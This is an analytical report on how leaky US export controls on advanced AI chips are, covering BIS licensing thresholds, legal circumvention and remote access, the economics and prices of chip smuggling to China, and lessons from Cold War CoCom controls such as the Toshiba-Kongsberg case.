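# Can semiconductor export controls be leakproof? Enforcement, the cost of evasion and firm performance thresholds

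## The claim and the rules it concerns

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licences and pursues violators. Many chips have still reached China, some through smugglers and some through legal routes, so defenders of the controls have to explain how controls can be useful even when they leak.

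Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, gave one of the plainest answers to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. "No export control regime is 100% leakproof," Rasser said; the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". To this Rasser adds a proposal about the rules themselves: chips above certain performance thresholds should not go to end users in countries of concern at all, whatever the stated end use. (The end user is whoever will finally hold the chip, the end use is what they mean to do with it, and a country of concern is one that a law or bill names as a security risk.)

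James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, is more optimistic in the same article. Sanders thinks the United States could cut AI chip smuggling "to negligible levels if it wanted to", mainly with technology that verifies where a chip is, and that only political will is missing. Sanders also thinks the controls work even with current levels of smuggling, because they make AI development much more expensive for China than for its rivals.

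These positions are closer than they sound. Rasser and Sanders could both be right, because "negligible" is not zero; they differ over how much would still get through after a serious effort. Hardly anyone disputes that no regime is perfect, and the same point could be made in defence of a useless regime as easily as a good one. Rasser's argument therefore depends on "costly", "risky" and "limited", none of which Rasser quantifies.

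Other defenders argue along the same lines. In a brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, maintained that well-targeted controls need not be perfect to be powerful (FDD, 2025). Critics draw the opposite lesson from the same leaks. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) call the present controls "the worst of both worlds" because key technology leaks to China while American firms lose some of their incentive to invest.

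The dispute mixes four questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether leakage can be zero, which the record of earlier controls helps answer. The second is how expensive, risky and slow evasion is, and black-market prices, prison sentences and delays bear on that. The third is how much gets through, which requires estimating a trade that its participants hide. The fourth is where the line should be, which is a policy choice, since a line can be in the wrong place even if nobody ever crosses it illegally.

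### From the list to the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each kind a number. AI chips come under 3A090. The entry describes the chips in technical terms and names the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. Much of the regime depends on whether a destination is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts 24 of them, including China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. BIS treats Macau in the same way. In November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes this to a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that a buyer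 there may send a legally bought chip on to someone who is not allowed to have it.

An exporter that needs a licence can still apply for one, and its chances depend on the policy under which officials review the application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. In practice, refusal was almost certain, according to the law firm Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts. When journalists write that Washington has "banned" a chip, they usually mean a licence requirement with a presumption of denial.

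In January 2026 BIS moved some powerful chips from the stricter policy to the looser one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau if the chip stays below two limits, one on computing speed and one on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 is the best-known chip that qualifies. The exporter has to meet a long set of conditions:

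- shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American customers;
- an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment;
- the receiving company must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the change in a BIS press statement, arguing that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Ten months later John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale" to China. The two statements are consistent only because "most advanced" now excludes the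 H200.

Nvidia has its chips made largely in Taiwan, so US export controls would achieve little if they stopped at the American border. Two rules extend them to foreign-made goods. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. According to CSIS, Washington used it in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei, on the ground that TSMC's factories use American machines. The de minimis rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. In most cases US controls apply once those parts make up 25 percent of the product's value, but for some items any American content is enough. Resale from one foreign country to another, or within a single foreign country, can also require a licence.

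Export controls can legally apply to firms that do not obey them. According to CSIS, when BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines in December 2024, it did not expect Chinese firms inside China to comply. It meant the rule to constrain American and allied companies, which have a great deal to lose if they are caught breaking it.

### Buyer, purpose or speed

BIS can control exports based on who the buyer is, what the buyer will do with the item, or how capable the item is. The current rules use all three criteria.

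Restrictions by end user include the Entity List, a register of named companies that can receive American goods only under licence, and a broader test of nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for these chips wherever its office is, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Vietnam counts as Chinese. These rules are hard to apply because a seller has to know who is behind the customer, and some customers lie about it. The Cipher Brief cites congressional testimony that Huawei used shell companies to get about two million chiplets (the small dies from which a larger processor is assembled) from TSMC.

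End-use lines suit items with both harmless and worrying applications. Many chipmaking machines work equally well in factories for older or advanced chips, so the rules depend on what the factory makes. This approach can fail badly when factories are linked. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes an advanced and a non-advanced factory, both run by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, with an automated overhead track carrying silicon wafers between them. They were in effect a single factory, so a machine sold for the permitted half could also serve the advanced half.

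A performance threshold applies regardless of intent. The seller reads the chip's speed off a datasheet, and a laboratory can check it. But designers also know the threshold and can build a chip just below it, as they did repeatedly after 2022.

Rasser's proposal would base controls on a chip's performance and the buyer's country, regardless of the stated purpose. The United States has no such firm threshold. Even above the January 2026 limits, which resemble one, licence applications face only a presumption of denial, and BIS removed the H200 from that presumption with a rule that took effect the day it was published. Below the limits, chips far faster than those that first require a licence can be licensed for export to China, and the decision depends partly on the buyer's identity and purpose.

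### Measuring a chip

The unit in which BIS draws these lines is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

AI models spend most of their computing time on one step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for this step, in trillions per second. The industry counts each step as two operations, so the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is the speed that a manufacturer prints on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip typically works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the length puts the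 different modes on one scale. For example, a TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip's modes give different TPPs, the highest counts.

One trap is that manufacturers like to advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation and which often come out at double the ordinary figure. BIS counts only the "dense" speed, without that shortcut. Nvidia's dense figures at 16 bits give these values:

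| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Treatment under entry 3A090 and the January 2026 policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Not covered by the entry, which tests TPP together with a second measure, explained below |
| H100, H200 | about 989 | about 15,800 | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the conditions are met |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

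The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, begins at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200 has more than three times that. BIS evidently set the ceiling for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000, to fit products already on the market. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies, has a TPP of roughly 20,900 by AMD's figures.

If BIS limited only TPP, a company could easily get around the limit by selling several small chips, each under it, in place of a large one. So BIS also uses a second measure.

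Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area.

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The area, in square millimetres, covers the logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under 3A090.a if its density is at least 5.92. An H100, with a die of about 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19.

A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt from both tiers if their TPP is under 4,800, which excludes most gaming hardware. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after these thresholds were published. Its TPP is 32 points, or a little over one percent, below the 2,400 threshold. If its die area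 is the same as the H100's, its density is about 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 threshold.

Neither formula accounts for memory. A fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly, so two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently in use. This is why the January 2026 policy has a second limit, which requires the chip's memory to move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

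### Illegal and legal leakage

The H20 was legal, which matters for what "leakproof" means. CSIS separates illegal evasion of the controls from legal circumvention, in which companies stay within the letter of the rules. Illegal evasion includes smuggling controlled chips into a restricted country and lying to a seller about the end user. The standard example of legal circumvention dates from the first version of the rules, which applied to a chip only if its connection to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed that connection to 400 on the A800 and 300 on the H800, and sold both to China until BIS changed the rule in 2023.

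Agents and prosecutors cannot stop a lawful sale unless the rules change. Rasser's standard does not fit such sales well either, because a buyer who breaks no law does not risk arrest or pay a smuggler's premium, though the chip may be worse. Sanders's forecast is also about smuggling, so it could come true in full while Chinese companies kept getting American computing power by other means.

The most important of these has been remote access, in which a company uses chips in another country over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the practice's legality to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud falls outside the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese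 developer chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

The November 2026 rule narrows this route without closing it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), another law firm's analysis, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. At the values above, that is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s, counted across linked sites. Smaller rentals remain lawful under this provision, BIS will review applications for larger ones case by case, and the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable.

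## What evasion costs: deterrence theory and black-market prices

Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* gave economists their standard way of connecting the cost of evasion with its risk. Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more by breaking it than by obeying it. A government can shrink the expected gain by catching more offenders or punishing them more harshly. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman applied the idea to drug markets in *Risks and Prices* (1986), treating enforcement as a kind of tax. Dealers charge users more to make up for the goods they lose and the prison terms they risk.

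For chips the sum looks like this. A smuggler buys servers at cost C and resells them in China at price R. With probability p the authorities seize the goods, and the smuggler then also pays a fine F. On average, smuggling pays while

(1 − p)R − C − pF > 0.

The smuggler spends the cost C whatever happens, collects the resale price R only if the goods get through, and pays the fine F only if they do not. The smuggler breaks even when the probability of losing a shipment, p, equals (R − C) ÷ (R + F). If the resale price is one and a half times the cost and there is no fine, this is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, so the smuggler can lose one shipment in three and still break even. A fine of twice the cost lowers that to 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or one in seven.

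| Resale price | Break-even chance of seizure, no fine | Break-even chance, fine of twice the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the cost | 1 in 3 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 times the cost | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |

Enforcement partly offsets its own deterrent effect. If a crackdown drives out half the smugglers, chips become scarcer in China, R rises, and the remaining smugglers can tolerate more seizures. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) shows that when buyers cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price rises, a crackdown increases the total amount they spend on smuggled goods.

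The formula also assumes that smugglers care only about their average profit. A risk-averse smuggler would quit well before that profit fell to zero. Becker noted that offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of capture than to the size of the penalty. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime found much better evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people than that its severity does.

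### Fines that nobody can collect

A fine of twice the cost is close to the legal maximum. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If officials take the resale price as the value, the fine in the first example rises to three times the cost, and the break-even chance of being caught falls to one in nine. A criminal court can also impose a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Since $1 million is only 2 percent of a $50 million deal, prison is the stronger deterrent in a criminal case. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods, which a server maker would fear more than most fines.

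These penalties matter only to people whom an American court can reach. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and a broker in Shenzhen who owns nothing in America can ignore a fine. The owners of a shell company in Southeast Asia can empty it before the fine arrives. F should include only what somebody can collect, which is roughly zero for these people, so the more lenient column of the table applies to them.

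Even that column overstates how effective enforcement is, because it rests on the assumption that the authorities seize the goods. Learning about a shipment a year later is easier than stopping it at the port. The research institute Epoch AI makes this distinction in its study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), noting that catching a repeat offender can expose a whole series of earlier deals. Its middle estimate is that 25 percent of smuggled computing power has come to light, within a range of 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI based the figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is more an analogy than a measurement.

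To see what the distinction does, split p in two. Let q be the chance of seizure on the way and d the chance that investigators trace the deal at some point. The condition becomes

(1 − q)R − C − dF > 0.

This example uses a resale price of 1.5C, an illustrative seizure rate of 5 percent and Epoch AI's figure of 25 percent for d. A smuggler facing a collectable fine of 2C expects to lose about 0.08C per shipment. If the fine can't be collected, the smuggler expects to make about 0.43C. The investigators are equally good in both cases, but they deter the smuggler only when the fine can be collected.

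Smugglers can therefore do best by arranging the chain so that the people with the most to lose carry the least risk. The Chinese end carries little risk because, as Epoch AI points out, selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), for which GamersNexus' hardware reviewers travelled through Asia to meet middlemen and users, concludes that the black market operates in China as an ordinary market. The weak point is at the other end, where somebody has to buy from Nvidia or from a company that builds servers with its chips. That buyer or its suppliers often have staff, assets and a reputation in countries that cooperate with Washington. Late detection is dangerous for them because each old shipment discovered is a separate violation.

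### The buyer's bill

A Chinese company with a fixed hardware budget gets a third fewer chips if it pays a 50 percent markup, and half as many if the price doubles. The fraction lost is 1 − C/R, where C is the price without the markup and R is the price with it. When there is no fine, this is also the probability of being caught at which a smuggler breaks even.

A 50 percent markup reduces the number of chips a fixed budget can buy by at most a third, and its effect on a whole AI project is smaller. If servers make up half the cost of a data centre, the markup adds 25 percent to the total and cuts what the budget buys by a fifth. A company that buys only a third of its chips from smugglers pays about 17 percent more per chip on average and gets a seventh fewer chips for the same money. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the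 end of 2025. Sanders's argument that the controls make AI much more expensive for China holds only if the markup is higher than 50 percent or there are large costs elsewhere, for example from having to use slower chips.

Evasion has some drawbacks that black-market prices don't reflect. The most obvious is delay, though for a long time delays were short. Quartz reported that more than 70 distributors were openly marketing restricted processors, many promising delivery within weeks. A month's wait takes about 2 percent off the useful life of a chip that works for four years.

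Nvidia also will not service or support unlawfully diverted servers, according to Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown*. This is a real loss for buyers of such expensive machines, but the Chinese market has replaced some of that support. GamersNexus found independent repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards of banned chips. In 2025, Chinese vendors were advertising on TikTok and RedNote with testing and after-sales support included, according to the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes.

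Lot size matters especially to developers training large AI models, who spread one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The chips need to sit on one fast network, and it helps greatly if they are identical, because slower chips hold up the rest. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Sanders works, found 132 chip listings on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for loose cards, though CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable. At the server average, a developer who wanted 24,000 matching chips would have to buy the entire stock of 20 listings.

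Some orders were larger. An electrical appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million, according to Liu, in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*. Having to buy chips in small lots mainly hinders the few developers trying to train models at the largest scale. A company that only wants to run finished models is hardly affected, because it can spread the work over separate machines.

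Large companies also fear American sanctions. Industry sources told Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters in April 2026 that many Chinese technology firms therefore avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books and prefer that someone else own the servers. The threat of sanctions may deter a company more than any markup if it has foreign customers and investors, but companies without them can disregard it.

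### Prices in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's tables of reported smuggling include two deals with both a purchase and a resale price. In one, a seller bought about $50 million of goods and sold them for $103 million, a markup of 106 percent. In the other, goods bought for $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28 percent. Without a fine, the first seller could have lost about half of all such shipments and still broken even, and the second about a fifth. With a collectable fine of twice the purchase price on each lost shipment, those shares drop to 26 and 8 percent.

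The two markups differ mainly because the sellers had paid different prices, about $25,000 per chip in the first deal and $37,500 in the second. An earlier middleman may already have taken a cut of the second deal. The buyers paid similar prices, roughly $51,500 per chip for about 2,000 H100s or their equivalent in the first deal and $48,000 per chip for 4,800 in the second. The appliance company's order works out at $50,000 per chip, so Chinese buyers seem to have faced a going rate of about $50,000. That is about double the maker's price of $25,000, at the top of the range of 1.5 to 2 times that Epoch AI gives for resale in general. These figures come from investigative reporting, which relies partly on what brokers chose to tell journalists.

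In September 2024, however, the Financial Times reported that small Chinese cloud companies were charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, while comparable American companies charged about $10. The A100 had been under export controls for almost two years, so renters in China should have been paying more. This is the hardest single observation to reconcile with the view that the controls made computing expensive at that time.

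The report shows only that, for work an A100 could handle, a Chinese start-up was at no cost disadvantage against an American one. It does not prove that smuggling was cheap. The A100 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's newest design, and rents depend on all the chips in the country, including those that Chinese companies imported lawfully before October 2022. A glut of data centres would also have pushed rents down.

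In July 2025 a rack with eight B200s, then among Nvidia's best chips, cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) in China, a markup of 50 percent according to Digitimes. Late that year a server with eight B300s, the next model, cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) there, according to The Next Web (2026). American buyers were paying about $500,000, according to Reuters figures cited by Benzinga. The markup had fallen to about 15 percent, which is very little for a product that the United States wants to keep out of China entirely. At that price, even a smuggler with no other expenses would lose money if the authorities seized more than one shipment in eight, or more than one in twenty if they also collected a fine of twice the shipment's cost.

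A low premium can mean that smugglers run little risk and compete hard with each other, or that buyers have alternatives. In 2025 a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, and few would pay a smuggler double when they could do that. Lawful sales have a similar effect. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that sellers were reportedly offering H200s to China at $27,000 each, against $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. While an offer like that stands, a smuggler cannot charge much more for the same chip. The low premium of late 2025 therefore fits either lax enforcement or the availability of alternatives, and neither supports the view that evasion was costly then.

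### The rise of 2026

Prices then rose sharply. The table applies the formula to the reported price of an eight-chip B300 server. The sources give no American price after April 2026, so the later rows use the April price of $550,000.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Break-even chance of seizure, no fine | Break-even chance, fine of twice the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $570,000 | $500,000 | 13% | 5% |
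| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 45% | 21% |
| Mid-2026 | $1.1 million | $550,000 | 50% | 25% |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 80% | 58% |
| December 2026 | $3 million | $550,000 | 82% | 60% |

The mid-year price comes from TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, and the November price comes from Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The South China Morning Post found the December price, which is an asking price, and 方 (2026) relayed it in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

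When a server costs $3 million in China, a budget that would buy 100 in the United States buys 18 there. This is the kind of cost Rasser had in mind, but enforcement may not account for all of it. Pan and colleagues reported two causes for the rise up to April: a crackdown on smuggling had sharply reduced supply, and Chinese technology companies badly wanted more computing power. Demand also pushed up prices outside China. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites an index by the New York start-up Liquid Compute, in which the hourly price of renting a B300 rose 70 percent, from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. American renters, who faced no export control, thus paid an increase larger than the smuggler's markup of mid-2025.

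The American purchase price is also a doubtful benchmark. It rose by only 10 percent between late 2025 and April, but Nvidia can hold its list price steady and make customers wait, while a Shenzhen reseller charges as much as buyers will pay. Some of the apparent premium may therefore reflect ordinary scarcity that doesn't show up in the list price. Still, worldwide demand cannot plausibly explain a fivefold rise in one country. Even if the American price had doubled since April, a Chinese buyer in December would have been paying 2.7 times as much as an American buyer.

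Prices of older and weaker hardware rose as well. James (2026) reported in June, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that servers with the A100, a 2020 design, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. TechSpot reports that the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. Buyers who could not get the best chips were bidding for the next best, as one would expect if smugglers were bringing in fewer B300s.

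Rents lagged behind purchase prices. In April a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to Benzinga's summary of the Reuters report. That is about $4.65 per chip per hour. The Liquid Compute index was then somewhere between $4.55 and $7.72, so Chinese companies were renting at about the world price or less, while those buying servers paid nearly double the world price. Yearly contracts are usually cheaper than hourly ones, which partly explains the low rents. The landlords had probably also bought their servers before prices rose. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan would take about three years to earn back its price, before electricity. The spring price rise therefore hurt companies that wanted new servers but had little effect on those that could rent older ones.

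Within about two weeks of the remote-access rule of November 2026, B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10 percent, according to 方, while the Liquid Compute index fell 7 percent from its October level, to $7.19. People in the trade told CNBC that sellers were meanwhile offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres with Chinese customers (Stan 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, based on the CNBC report). The chip became more expensive inside China while it became cheaper outside, which is better evidence that a control has an effect than any price in China alone, because a worldwide surge in demand would have moved both prices the same way. However, this evidence concerns a legal route and covers only a few weeks.

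Surplus servers in Southeast Asia lower the smuggler's C, and the shortage in China raises R. By the formula, a smuggler who buys at $550,000 and sells at $3 million can lose four shipments out of five and still break even. If risk alone held smugglers back, that margin should draw in newcomers until it shrank. This had not happened by early December, when Shenzhen resellers told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock and that buyers would have to settle for an H200, an H100 or even an A100. Either suppliers had become much more careful about whom they sold to, or the newcomers had not yet had time to deliver. The asking price for an out-of-stock server is also weak evidence of what buyers pay.

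### Buyers who can ignore the price

A commercial cloud company stops buying servers when rents no longer cover their price, but a state-backed buyer can keep buying. If a military research institute wanted 50 B300 servers, they would cost $27.5 million at the American price and $150 million at the December price in China. The difference would ruin a start-up but is a minor item in a national defence budget. Such an institute sells nothing abroad, so it has no reason to fear that American sanctions would hurt its finances. The other burdens of evasion are also small, since the institute can buy all 50 servers at once.

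High prices do least to deter military buyers, even though Washington gives military use as a main reason for the controls. They do more to limit large purchases. A state that wanted 100,000 smuggled B300s would need 12,500 servers, which would cost $37.5 billion instead of about $7 billion, a large difference even for a government. Finding that many servers would be a bigger obstacle, because the sellers in this market had none in stock.

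## Earlier controls: the Cold War regime and the supercomputer limits of the 1990s

Price data for smuggled chips go back only a few years, but Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc for 45 years, the nearest thing to a long trial of export controls against a determined rival. They coordinated these controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949. Its members were most of the NATO countries, Japan and, from 1989, Australia. Their officials met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods to withhold, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery with both civilian and military uses. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. The members dissolved it in 1994.

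The Soviet Union used its intelligence services to get around export control lists. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) report in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that about a thousand KGB agents were seeking foreign technology by the early 1980s, some sixty of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. Agents bribed customs officials, set up dummy companies and placed people inside Western firms. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services.

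Some of the leakage was legal. A CoCom member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item, and in the 1970s there were thousands of exceptions each year. An American company used one to sell the Soviets precision machines for grinding ball bearings, and the machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

### Eight milling machines

The best-known breach concerned submarine propellers. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to track, and cutting one takes a large computer-controlled milling machine. CoCom barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) traces how the Soviets got them. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with KGB links, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki then approached Toshiba Machine,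 in which the Toshiba Corporation held 50.8 percent. A deal in April 1981 covered four nine-axis machines at $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers to control them.

Both companies got their governments' approval by lying. Toshiba Machine claimed to be selling a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, and Kongsberg labelled its equipment "spare parts". After the machines arrived, Kongsberg employees restored their full capability, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Toshiba Machine then sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million as "drilling machines". CoCom's axis limit applied whatever the buyer's purpose, much like the firm threshold Rasser wants for chips, but it failed here because officials relied on the seller to report the number of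 axes.

American intelligence first heard of the machines in 1986, five years after the first deal. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an unnamed CIA officer's account in the agency's journal, records that Japan rejected the allegations three times, once based on information from Toshiba, before it opened an investigation in April 1987. It also describes how hard it was to turn good intelligence into legal proof. An inquiry commissioned by Toshiba later found that records had been burned and whistle-blowers silenced, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

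Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London estimates lost the company over $100 million in business. The two illegal sales had brought in $28.1 million. If the profit margin was the same on both the illegal sales and the lost business, the sales were worth making only if the chance of being caught was below about 28 percent. The company had some reason to think the risk was that low. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. Norwegian police later found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. If most of those sales broke the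 rules, the Toshiba case accounted for only about a twentieth of the illegal trade.

Nobody established how much harm the machines did. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be useful. American officials also contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

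If the propeller mills did what the Pentagon said, the eight that got through were enough to defeat the purpose of the controls, because a shipyard needs only a few. AI chips are different because computing power grows with the number of chips, so a developer with a tenth as many has roughly a tenth of the computing power. Limiting the scale of evasion is therefore a more sensible aim for AI chips than it was for machine tools. Chipmaking machines are closer to the propeller mills, since a factory needs relatively few of each kind and can run them for many years.

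### Lind and Mastanduno's three lessons

Lind and Mastanduno draw three discouraging lessons from CoCom. The first is that the list of controlled goods grows, which weakens enforcement and tempts partners to defect. Civilian technology contributes to military power, so officials can always find a reason to add another item. Presidents use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians attack each other for leaving gaps. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anybody could buy in a shop. A longer list gives the same officials more licence applications to process and covers more goods that allied governments see no point in withholding.

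The AI chip rules grew in this way from 2022 to 2024. BIS extended licensing to 43 more countries in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. Lind and Mastanduno expected more growth under the second Trump administration, which has since added the remote-access rule but has also eased the review of H200 sales. Once a government trades controls for other things, the list can shrink as easily as it can grow. The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again by August, reportedly in return for Chinese minerals.

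Their second lesson is that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that today's regime leaks in the same way, while China makes better use of what it gets than the Soviet Union did. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet Union's continued lag to its economy. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new technology put those quotas at risk. Factories had no competitors and did not have to please consumers. Soviet industries also had few direct links with one another, so advances in one rarely spread to others. Engineers copied Western plants, but by the time a copy was running, the West had newer technology. At one chemical plant, the managers had British suppliers rewrite the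 instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and making three turns counterclockwise. Chinese companies, by contrast, compete worldwide and have a long record of absorbing foreign technology, for example in solar panels and batteries.

If this is right, the Soviet lag is poor evidence that controls work, because it would have happened anyway. But the two causes are hard to separate, as the authors acknowledge. They cite the economist Philip Hanson, who judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. The embargo was also partly to blame for the poor absorption of technology, since a factory absorbs technology badly when it cannot order spare parts or call the manufacturer.

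The explanation also fits chipmaking machines better than AI chips. Buyers of AI chips have little technology to absorb, since a Chinese engineer who knows Nvidia's software can use a smuggled H100 right away. Copying the machines that make such chips is much closer to what the Soviets failed to do, although China starts with a large chip industry of its own.

Faster product cycles both help and hinder enforcement. A propeller mill is useful for decades, but a developer who wants to keep up in AI has to replace chips every few years, so a smuggling route has to stay open. But if investigators take five years to uncover a sale, as they did with Toshiba, the chips will already be obsolete. Seizures and refused sales therefore matter more for chips than they did for machine tools, and late prosecutions do less to limit the damage.

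The third lesson is that export controls can strain alliances. Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom enjoyed better conditions for cooperation than exist today, but still caused quarrels that disrupted American alliances. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that reached European companies working on a pipeline project with the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so they have far more to lose than CoCom members did.

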